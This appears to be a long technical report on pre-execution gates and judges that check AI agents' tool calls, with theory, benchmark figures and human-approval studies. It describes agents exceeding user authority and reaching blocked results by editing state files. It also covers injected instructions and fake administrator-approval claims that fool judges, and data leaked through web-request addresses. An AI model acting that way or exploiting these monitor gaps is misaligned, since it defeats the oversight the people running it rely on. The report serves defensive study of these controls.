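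The rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation isn't a safety property, because an unconfirmed payment could always be confirmed later. An edit automaton can still enforce the rule by holding each payment until the program issues the confirmation and then releasing both, so a payment that is never confirmed is never sent.

The method needs moments when everything so far obeys the rule, because only then can the monitor release the actions it is holding. Ligatti and colleagues show that edit automata can enforce any rule where an endless run is valid exactly when such moments keep recurring. This covers every safety property and some other rules, but not the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program could run forever, always opening the next file before closing the last. It would close every file, but some file would always be open, so the monitor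 could never release anything.

Delay also fails when the program needs the real result. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that can't hold back an email until it has checked what the program does with the reply, because there will be no reply unless the email is sent. The payment rule has the same problem if the confirmation comes from a supplier who is waiting for the money.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule that blocks logins for three minutes after a failed attempt, because it can refuse the login. It can't enforce a rule that the program must answer every request within three minutes. This is a safety property, but the monitor can't stop time from passing, so it can't prevent the violation.

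Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, also ask whether the monitor could perform an action itself. They class sending an email as an action the monitor can block but not perform. A gate often can't perform the agent's actions either, for example because it lacks the password for the agent's account.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible. Its running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, never transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in a day, and send nothing after the user revokes its access.

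Ray defines a gate as a program with three inputs: the effects so far, the proposed action, and a judge's assessment of questions such as whether an email contains personal data. Before the action runs, the gate allows, blocks or replaces it based on these inputs.

A gate is sound if the effects never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it leaves every action unchanged whenever the agent's proposals obey the rule. A gate can be sound just by blocking everything, or transparent just by allowing everything, so Ray counts a rule as enforced only if the gate is both.

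Ray's first theorem assumes that the judge is always right. A gate can then enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can work out, from its record and the judge's answers, whether the next action would break it. (The rule must also allow at least one run.)

One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate records the effects of actions and blocks any action that would complete a violation. Since a blocked action has no effect, the record still obeys the rule. An agent that follows the rule never proposes such an action, so the gate never interferes with it.

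The other half shows that only safety properties are enforceable. If a rule is not a safety property, some run breaks it even though the agent could still have complied after any finite number of steps. At each step, the gate can't distinguish this run from one that will comply, so a transparent gate must allow the action, and it ends up allowing the entire run. Letting the gate choose at random or replace actions doesn't help.

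Under the payment rule, the gate has to allow or block a payment immediately, before the agent confirms it. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the money is gone. If the gate blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed in the next step. An edit automaton avoids this problem by postponing the decision. An engineer who can't postpone the decision can require confirmation before payment. This stricter rule is a safety property, but it forbids some runs that the original rule allowed.

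Two of the assistant's three rules need no judgement. For the daily limit, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would take the total over the limit. For the revocation rule, it only has to record whether the user has revoked access. The theorem therefore shows that the gate can enforce both rules exactly.

The results may still be harmful. The theorem treats a block as having no effect, and Ray leaves out delays, retries and similar consequences. A gate could enforce the daily limit perfectly and still leave a transfer half finished by blocking its second call.

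### What the gate has to see

Alglave and Cousot (2026) prove in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* that a gate can accept all acceptable actions and no others only if it receives different information in any two situations that call for different decisions. If the information is the same, a sound gate must refuse in both.

At PocketOS, a gate that read only the volume's identifier would have had to refuse every deletion, including those of test volumes. If it had also been able to look up what the volume held, it could have refused only the dangerous deletions.

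The facts also have to be current. In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an agent helps Oma renew her passport. It checks her draft application and records that the draft is ready, but then Oma edits a required field. The successful check is still in the agent's context, but it applies to the earlier draft, so a gate has to look for a check of the new one. Alglave and Cousot treat Oma's edits, like other changes by users or the outside world, as steps that no gate can suppress.

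### Misses and false blocks

Any judge will sometimes be wrong about whether an email contains personal data. The judge is often another language model that gives each proposal a risk score. The gate then blocks proposals that score at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets more violations through (misses), and lowering it blocks more harmless actions (false blocks).

For any given miss rate, the available information determines the lowest possible false-block rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the gate reaches that rate by dividing the probability of the information given a violation by its probability given a harmless action, and blocking when the ratio is high enough. No other rule or combination of judges using the same information can do better. Additional information can lower the limit but never raise it, although a longer prompt may still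 make a particular judge less accurate.

Small miss rates add up over a task. If an agent proposes 20 violations and the gate has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray proves that, as a result, some questions can't be answered from logs of an agent running without a gate. Two agents can have identical logs without a gate, yet after a block one stops while the other proposes a new violation. The second agent needs a gate that keeps blocking, even though this causes more false blocks, but the logs don't show which agent is which. A company therefore has to test its agent with the gate switched on.

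Ray calculates a small example in which a gate blocks fewer harmless proposals if it remembers what it has already blocked. If the gate blocks the agent's first proposal, the agent gets a second try. The second proposal gets the same score in every case, but it is a violation 60 percent of the time if the first one scored high and 2 percent if the first one scored low. With the risk of harm held at 5 percent, a gate that remembered the first score blocked an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task. A gate that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14.

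### The conformal certificate

Ray also uses conformal calibration, a statistical method, to choose a threshold with a proven limit on misses. Suppose a company has the judge's scores for 99 known violations and wants to miss at most 5 percent of new ones. It sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The 99 scores divide the scale into 100 intervals. If new violations come from the same source as the known ones, the next score is equally likely to fall in any interval, and the gate misses the violation only if its score falls in one of the lowest five.

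To limit the risk for a whole task, the company can divide the 5 percent by the number of calls. For a task with 20 calls, the limit is 0.25 percent per call, which requires at least 399 known violations. With fewer, the method sets the threshold below every score and the gate blocks everything. The company can avoid the division by calibrating on entire tasks, but then whole recorded tasks have to resemble future ones.

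The certificate limits the average risk over many tasks and many possible sets of examples, not the risk of one particular task. It also doesn't limit false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything satisfies it.

It also fails against an attacker who changes what the judge reads. If the attacker can raise the miss rate by up to η on each of H calls, the limit on risk rises from δ to δ + Hη. With 20 calls and an η of 5 percentage points, the limit exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. A company can compensate with a stricter threshold only if it has proved that η is below δ/H. Baheri and Wei's certificate, by contrast, covers even the worst controller, but only if an engineer has recorded every relevant fact as a predicate.

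### Ray's experiments

Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with hidden malicious instructions. Each judge scored 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals, given as plain instructions without tool calls. The probability that a judge scored a random attack above a random request ranged from 66 to 86 percent, and larger models were not consistently better.

These scores were too weak for a useful certificate. At a 5 percent limit, every judge's gate blocked everything, because only half of the 35 attacks were available for calibration, which was too few. At 10 percent, a gate using Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters missed 1 percent of the attacks but blocked 78 percent of the ordinary requests. On 60 hand-written tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge calibrated to the same limit did much better, missing 6 percent of violations and blocking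 3 percent of harmless calls. The share of harmless requests a gate must block to earn a certificate therefore depends heavily on how easily its judge can recognise the violations.

Another test used 123 pairs of identical calls. The instruction came from the user in one call of each pair and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When the judges also saw the source of the instruction, the 7-billion-parameter judge ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter judge gave both calls the same score in 108 pairs, and a half-billion-parameter judge did so in all 123. A record of where instructions come from therefore helps only if the judge can use it.

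Ray then added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Gemma's rose from 23 to 80 percent. The changes for the other three, including two Claude 4.5 models, were too small to distinguish from chance. The claim would not affect the daily limit or the revocation rule, because a gate can enforce those without reading the text.

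The last experiment placed gates in front of a running agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, for 949 AgentDojo runs each.

| Gate's judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge prevented most attacks, but a gate that blocks so many calls would stop many attacks by accident. If each attack depended on a single call and the agent never retried, random blocking at the same rates would have let about 14 of the 45 through. The judge let fewer through, but in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85 percent of calls and cut the completion rate from 26 to 16 percent. The reduction with the other gate was small enough to be chance.

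In a repeat of 389 of these runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the five to agents that changed course after the gate blocked an action. Some of the five may be noise, since the number of successful attacks without a gate fell from 45 to 38 when Ray repeated the same runs. All these models are small by late-2026 standards, so the rates are a poor guide to what current judges can do.

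### Why no check can judge all code

Reading a call that sends an email reveals most of its effect, but reading a call that runs a script may not. According to Rice's theorem, no program can correctly answer a given question about behaviour for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

For example, no gate can correctly determine for every script whether it will delete a database. Any harmless calculation can be put in a script that runs it and then deletes the database. The script deletes the database only if the calculation finishes. A gate that was always right about such scripts could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

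A gate can still judge many scripts correctly, and it can stay safe by rejecting any it can't clear. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a checker that must accept only programs that eventually finish. It could accept those that finish within 100 steps and reject all others. This checker would have no misses, but it would have false blocks, because many of the programs it rejects would finish later.

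The first of three main ways to avoid the general problem is to restrict the language. If an agent can only fill in the blanks of a few fixed database queries, a gate can determine what each one does. The same applies to the language in which a company writes its rules. Ray proves that if rules can raise and lower two counters and test them for zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. If the counters only go up and each rule compares one of them with a fixed number, a program can determine this. Spending limits and revocation rules can be written in this simpler language.

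The second way is proof-carrying code, which Schneider describes. The supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys a rule. Finding the proof may be hard, but a simple program can check it before the code runs, so nobody has to trust the supplier. For some rules, compilers can produce the proofs automatically. The proof covers only the stated rule, so code proven to stay within its own memory could still email a customer list to a stranger.

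The third way is isolation, which means running the code where it can't cause the forbidden effect or where a monitor checks each step. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), for example, turns rules into small monitors that run inside an operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and networks. Such a monitor doesn't have to predict what a script will do, because it can block a forbidden step just before it happens. A script that deletes a thousand files is one tool call but at least a thousand requests to the operating system, so the monitor has a recovery margin, measured in steps, that a gate on tool calls lacks.

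Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor may detect a violation late and have to roll back unfinished work, while a check of the code detects it before anything runs. They also show that rewriting a program before it runs can enforce some rules without deciding whether the original would have broken them. For example, a rewriter can keep a program from revealing that a secret file exists by changing the program so that any directory listing it retrieves omits the file.

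### What engineers have to prove

Physics provides much of what a safety proof for a vehicle needs. The equations of motion predict the effect of any command, and commands reach the vehicle only through its motors, brakes and control surfaces. For a gate that checks an AI agent's calls, engineers have to define harm, model what each call changes, and control every route by which the agent can act.

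Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way to send one, and that some of these may be buried deep in the system. An agent without an email tool might still send a message through a web form, a calendar invitation or a shell command.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general framework with similar parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started its Safeguarded AI programme to develop a "gatekeeper" based on this approach. Ray counts existing agent guardrails as instances of the framework, although most come with failure rates from tests rather than proofs.

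A gatekeeper of this kind still needs a fallback that is already known to be safe, in case the verifier can't find a proof for a proposed action. It also needs the fallback if the world stops behaving as the model predicts, because the proof then no longer applies. An industrial plant could return to its older controller, but an agent can often only stop, which may leave its work half done.

| What must hold | Vehicle with a fallback | Agent with a gate | Guaranteed safe AI |
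|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Physical limits, such as a minimum distance | A rule that covers every effect, including disclosures | Safety specification |
| Model of effects | Equations of motion, with limits on disturbances | What each call changes, for all its arguments | World model |
| Control of every route | The monitor can always take over the controls | No tool, script or credential bypasses the gate | The world model includes every route |
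| Information | Accurate and recent sensor readings | Current facts about the target, the user's permission and the source of the instruction | Evidence that the world still matches the model |
| Timing | The switch happens inside the recoverable set | The decision comes before the commit | The proof comes before the action |
| Safe alternative | The fallback works from every recoverable state | Blocking does no harm at that point in the task | A fallback for actions without a proof |

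## How well do checks before execution work, and what do they cost?

Engineers have to measure how much harm a gate prevents and how much useful work it stops, because a proof can only show that the gate follows its rule. Existing gates use fixed rules, reversibility scores, language models acting as judges, or people who approve calls one at a time. Published miss rates range from zero to more than 80 percent, partly because some tests are far harder than others.

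### Fixed rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions, and a response that applies only if every condition is true. One example rule is triggered whenever an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient isn't a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a prepared action instead, or make the model reconsider. Checking takes milliseconds.

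Wang and colleagues tried such rules on an agent that controls a robot arm. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto items on a list, so it can pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the category. With them, it carried out none, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

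In another test, a coding agent received instructions to write harmful or faulty programs. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 were in two categories where the rules flagged nothing and the agent had not written the flaw described in its instructions. Another 22 were in the category of side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program leaks secrets through indirect signals such as timing. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

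The hand-written rules were based on the benchmark's own descriptions of each risk, so the tests show that rules can express known dangers, but not that an engineer would anticipate them. The rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robot from a few examples caught only 71 percent of the hazards.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes a list of allowed calls for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the new list with the old one. If the new list only removes permissions, it takes effect at once, but somebody has to approve a list that adds any.

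Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever a to-do list in an email says. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The to-do list tells it to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model that writes the agent's permissions proposes allowing these calls, and the change waits for approval because it adds permissions. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the permission to post narrows automatically to messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, that addition would need approval too.

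This reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on the ASB benchmark. Only 6 percent of the changes on AgentDojo needed approval. The solver guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but permitted calls can still do harm. The Slack rule fixes the recipient but accepts any text, so a hijacked agent could still post a false summary. The design also has a setting that approves all additions automatically, which would remove the protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the more general objection that the guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong when they write them by hand.

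### An identity check for bank records

A single rule can be enough when the danger is well defined. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that serve simulated bank customers and must verify a customer's identity before changing any record.

They enforced this rule in two ways. In the first, a program inferred the phase of the conversation and sent the agent back to verification if it reached the execution phase too early. When the program inferred the wrong phase, the agent could still change a record. In the second, a gate intercepted each call that would change a record. If the agent had not yet logged a successful verification, the gate returned a request to verify instead of running the call.

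| Enforcement | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| By phase of the conversation | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| At the call itself | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

With the gate at the call, the agent made 467 changes, none of them before verification. This was expected, because the gate stops any call to make a change before verification. The more informative result is that the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a gate. The cost per task was about two and a half times as high, because having to verify first made some conversations longer.

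The table covers one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which seldom broke the rule anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 41.7 percent of tasks when it had all the documents it needed. Written instructions lowered this to 15.6 percent, but the model's completion rate also fell, from 25.0 to 15.6 percent. A gate at the call would have had many more violations to correct in that model, and might have disrupted more of its work.

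### Reversibility scores

Rules like these require someone to decide beforehand which calls are dangerous. The gate in *POLAR* instead checks whether a call can be undone. A human expert first lists which tools can undo which others, and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a call, the gate looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse it, working backwards from the most recent step and checking the conditions against the current database.

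Each step in this sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, the expert's confidence in it. An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the reversal leaves a loss behind, such as a cancellation fee, the score is w × (1 − loss). Steps that nobody can reverse, or that affect outsiders, score 0. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

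score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

For example, a step with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one with step scores of 1, 0.99 and 0.81 scores 0.81, just above the gate's threshold of 0.80. Using the minimum prevents high-scoring steps from offsetting a low-scoring one. A sequence of ten perfectly reversible steps and one irreversible step would average 0.91, but its minimum is 0, so the gate blocks it. The gate scores a candidate sequence without running it or simulating the state it would lead to.

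The test used simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with six language models and 150 runs for each pair of model and company. The gate improved the average task reward in 8 of the 18 pairs. The four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks. The two strongest models did worse with the gate in five of their six pairs. For example, Qwen3.5 27B's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on the airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on the retail tasks.

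In the retail tasks, the gate mostly blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods. These affect outsiders but are often what the customer wants, so an action that is hard to reverse can still be right. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the miss rate and false-block rate are unknown, and task reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. One variant of the gate recognised only exact inverses, and because the airline's list contained none, it refused almost every change. It still raised the reward of one of the weaker models by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full gate. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes may do better simply because the gate blocks most of its changes.

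### Model-based judges

Rules and scores cover only what somebody wrote down beforehand, but a language model can assess a call that nobody anticipated. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began using language models to judge calls in their coding agents, replacing most user approvals. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's version, called auto mode, was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November.

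Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by early April 2026, describes which calls the judge checks. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside its project without a check. Most other calls, including shell commands, first go through a quick filter that errs toward blocking. If the filter flags a call, the judge reasons about it at more length. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs, so that the agent's arguments and malicious text from web pages can't influence its decision.

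The second stage removes most false blocks but also lets through more calls that should be blocked. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, and both stages together blocked 0.4 percent. But on 52 real calls that had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few examples, the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but treated the user's request as permitting more than it did. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

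*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's judge for its coding agent Codex. Most of the agent's actions run in a sandbox without review, and the judge decides whether to allow those that need to leave it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the judge, which refused 7. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

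On synthetic tests, OpenAI's judge missed 9.7 percent of actions that overstepped the user's request. It missed only 0.7 percent of hidden-instruction attacks that aimed to run code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure rises to 9.8 percent when deletions and tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of these misses too minor to matter. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that the judge is not a deterministic guarantee and evaluates only requests to cross a boundary.

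An independent test produced much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or risks were not. Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the changes that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of all changes were edits to project files, which skip the judge. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often reached the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Among the changes that went to the judge, it missed 70.3 percent of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9 percent of those that didn't. Ji and colleagues emphasize that these were stress tests, so the rates don't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary work.

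People also disagree about such cases. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether a user had authorised each of 106 changes made by agents, and reached no clear majority on 28. In cases like these, a judge may be unable to decide correctly without asking the user. Even when the permissions are clear, judges can fail to apply them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) reports a test with 40 scenarios, each presenting the same operation under four different sets of circumstances. A judge that reviewed the requests directly got all four right in 22 scenarios. Of the other three review methods, the best did so in 34 and the worst in none.

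By August, Anthropic had results from larger tests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge missed 11 percent of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the judge with synthetic misbehaviour. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic fixed the weaknesses Apollo found.

| Published | Judge and test | Misses | False blocks |
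|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2026 | Auto mode: 52 real cases of overstepping, 10,000 ordinary calls (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| By April 2026 | Auto mode: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 5.7% | Not measured |
| April 2026 | Auto mode: ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% overall, 70.3% of those checked | 31.9% |
| April 2026 | Codex: synthetic overstepping, real requests to leave the sandbox (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% | At most 0.9% |
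| August 2026 | Auto mode: 1,053 planted commands (Anthropic) | 11% | Not measured |
| August 2026 | Auto mode: Apollo's attacks, after fixes (Anthropic) | 7% | Not measured |

A low rate of successful attacks can also be due more to the agent than to its judge. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09 percent succeeded with no judge at all. In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time without a judge and 5.83 percent of the time with OpenAI's judge.

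These judges add little expense and delay compared with the interruptions they replace. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says the checks may slightly increase cost and delay. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than it did when users approved each request. After a false block, the agent usually needs only one retry, because it is told why the call was refused and looks for another way. If auto mode refuses three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands the decisions back to the user.

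### Dry runs and simulated tools

A judge or a person can decide better when they can see a command's effect as well as the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of incidents with coding agents, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

In a dry run, the real tool works out what a call would change and reports it without making the change. At PocketOS, a preview that listed the contents of the volume would have shown customers' bookings. Anthropic has added a narrower check of this kind to auto mode. The judge receives the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, so it can consider what would be lost. The system also checks whether the destination is public before an agent uploads code.

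A simulated tool goes further and never touches the real system. In ToolEmu, a research system, a language model simulates the tool by generating a plausible result. Developers can use it to safely test what an agent would do with a payment system or a production database. Wang and colleagues object that ToolEmu can identify risks but can't enforce anything.

A simulation is also limited to the facts it starts with. Simulating the deletion at PocketOS would have required a guess about what the volume held, and the agent's own guess was wrong. A dry run reads the real state instead, but it requires a tool that offers a preview, and the preview covers only what the tool itself does. For an email, it can list the recipients but can't show what they will do with the message. A script without a preview has to be run before anyone can observe its effects, and it may behave differently in a test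 copy than in the real system.

The state may also change between the preview and the call. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in which the agent alters an action after someone approves it. The design ties each approval to one exact call, including details such as a payment's amount and recipient. The permission works once and expires, and the system rechecks current conditions when the agent uses it.

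### How carefully do people approve?

Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first article on auto mode, and 97 percent according to the one from August. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show carelessness. To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands.

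The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Having a person check what the judge had allowed would have caught few more, because the testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they weren't working on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. Its data from real work are consistent with the study's result but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.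 Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 43 percent of active command-line users have permanently allowed a program that can run almost anything, such as Python. The study of coding-agent incidents found that failures in user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information to judge the action.

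Evidence on habituation over months comes from code review, where people check an agent's finished work instead of its actions. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

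The agents may have earned some of this trust by improving. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality, but they consider habituation more likely because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. Reviewers took longer to respond, a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, probably more because of longer queues than closer reading.

People pay more attention to some requests for approval than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents and 3 percent of its individual permission prompts. Plans come up less often and show what the agent intends to do, though it can still depart from them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users more often approved actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each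 step to supervising the work as a whole, which helps only if they can interrupt in time.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a trade-off in the common ways of prompting the user less often. Permanent permissions let the agent do more unchecked, and a sandbox is safe only if somebody has configured it correctly.

### Counting the prompts a gate would cause

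In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi counted how many approval prompts a gate based on their reversibility classes would have produced in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have produced 1,904 prompts, or about one for every five calls. A simple rule that allows reading and requires approval for writing would have produced 1,895.

The gate also covered more attacks than the read/write rule. The attacker reached the goal in 47 of the runs with hidden instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the call responsible in 29 of them. Their gate would have requested confirmation for all 29 calls, compared with 18 for the read/write rule.

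All 11 additional cases depend on how the gate treats reading from the web. Fetching a page sends a request to an outside server, and an agent can put stolen data in the address. The gate therefore treats a web request as irreversible if the agent has already read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list, which was empty in the replay. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web requests as ordinary reading instead, their gate covered 18 of the 29 attacks, the same as the simple rule. The advantage thus comes from recognising one route for leaks, and a read/write rule that treated web requests the same way might do as well.

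The replay counts the prompts users would see but doesn't measure how they would respond. If users caught dangerous calls at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about 4 of the 29 attacks. The prompts would also have interrupted 651 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded at least once.

### Ten harmful calls in ten thousand

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are harmful, and that a gate has a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-block rate of 1 percent. The gate stops 9 of the harmful calls and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about one in twelve of the calls it stops is harmful, even though it classifies about 99 percent of all calls correctly.

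If the gate passes these 109 calls to a person, the reviewer will find nothing wrong with most of them and may start to approve them by habit. A reviewer who caught only 13.6 percent of the harmful calls would stop about 1 of the 9, so about 9 of the original 10 would go ahead, compared with 1 if the gate refused all 109 calls itself. Reviewers would probably do better if they knew that one prompt in twelve was dangerous.

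The table applies Anthropic's measured rates to the same 10,000 calls to show the tradeoff in catching more harmful ones. It assumes that the 52 cases of overstepping are typical of harmful cases.

| Gate | Harmful calls caught | Harmful calls missed | Harmless calls stopped | Harmful share of stopped calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% misses, 1% false blocks | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |
| Auto mode's quick filter alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 | 1% |
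| Auto mode's two stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |

Using the quick filter alone would catch about one more harmful call and stop about 800 more harmless ones. If each false block costs a dollar in delay, catching that harmful call costs about $800. That is too much to prevent overwriting a file that has a backup but well worth it to prevent deleting a company's only customer database, so no single threshold suits both calls.

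Harmful calls that a gate misses also add up when no one can undo them. At 10,000 calls a day, the first gate in the table lets one harmful call through each day. The company has one repair to make each day if someone can restore what the call changed, but otherwise it has 365 permanent losses after a year.

### Checking only the irreversible calls

Reserving the strictest checks for irreversible calls would reduce both false blocks and approval prompts. If 0.8 percent of calls are irreversible, as in the Anthropic figure that Cosmic reported, that is 80 of the 10,000 calls. A filter applied only to those 80, with a false-block rate of 8.5 percent, would stop about 7 harmless calls instead of 849. A person could also review all 80, with a dry run where the tool allows it, and would see far fewer prompts than under a rule that requires approval for every write. The remaining calls could run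 under fixed rules and backups.

The objection is that safety then depends on sorting the calls correctly. Let c be the share of harmful irreversible calls that are classified as irreversible, and g the share of those that the gate stops. The system then stops c × g of all harmful irreversible calls. If both are 90 percent, it stops 81 percent. If only 70 percent are classified correctly, even a perfect gate cannot stop more than 70 percent, and the misclassified calls run without a prompt or alarm to show that anything went wrong.

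Current labels are not good enough to dismiss this worry. Waghmare and Sufi's registry disagrees with the tools' own hints on about a quarter of the tools they could compare. Auto mode also sorts actions, exempting edits to project files on the grounds that version control makes them easy to review. Ji and colleagues found that more than a third of the changes in their test fell under this exemption. In the replay, prompting only for high-severity calls would have cut the prompts in harmless runs from 1,895 to 1,087, but it would have covered only 9 of the 29 attacks.

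An operator can reduce the risk by treating any unfamiliar call as irreversible. Sorting errors then mostly cause unnecessary checks, though too many of those checks would bring the fatigue back. Applying low-effort rules, such as the bank's identity check, to every call regardless of its label also helps.

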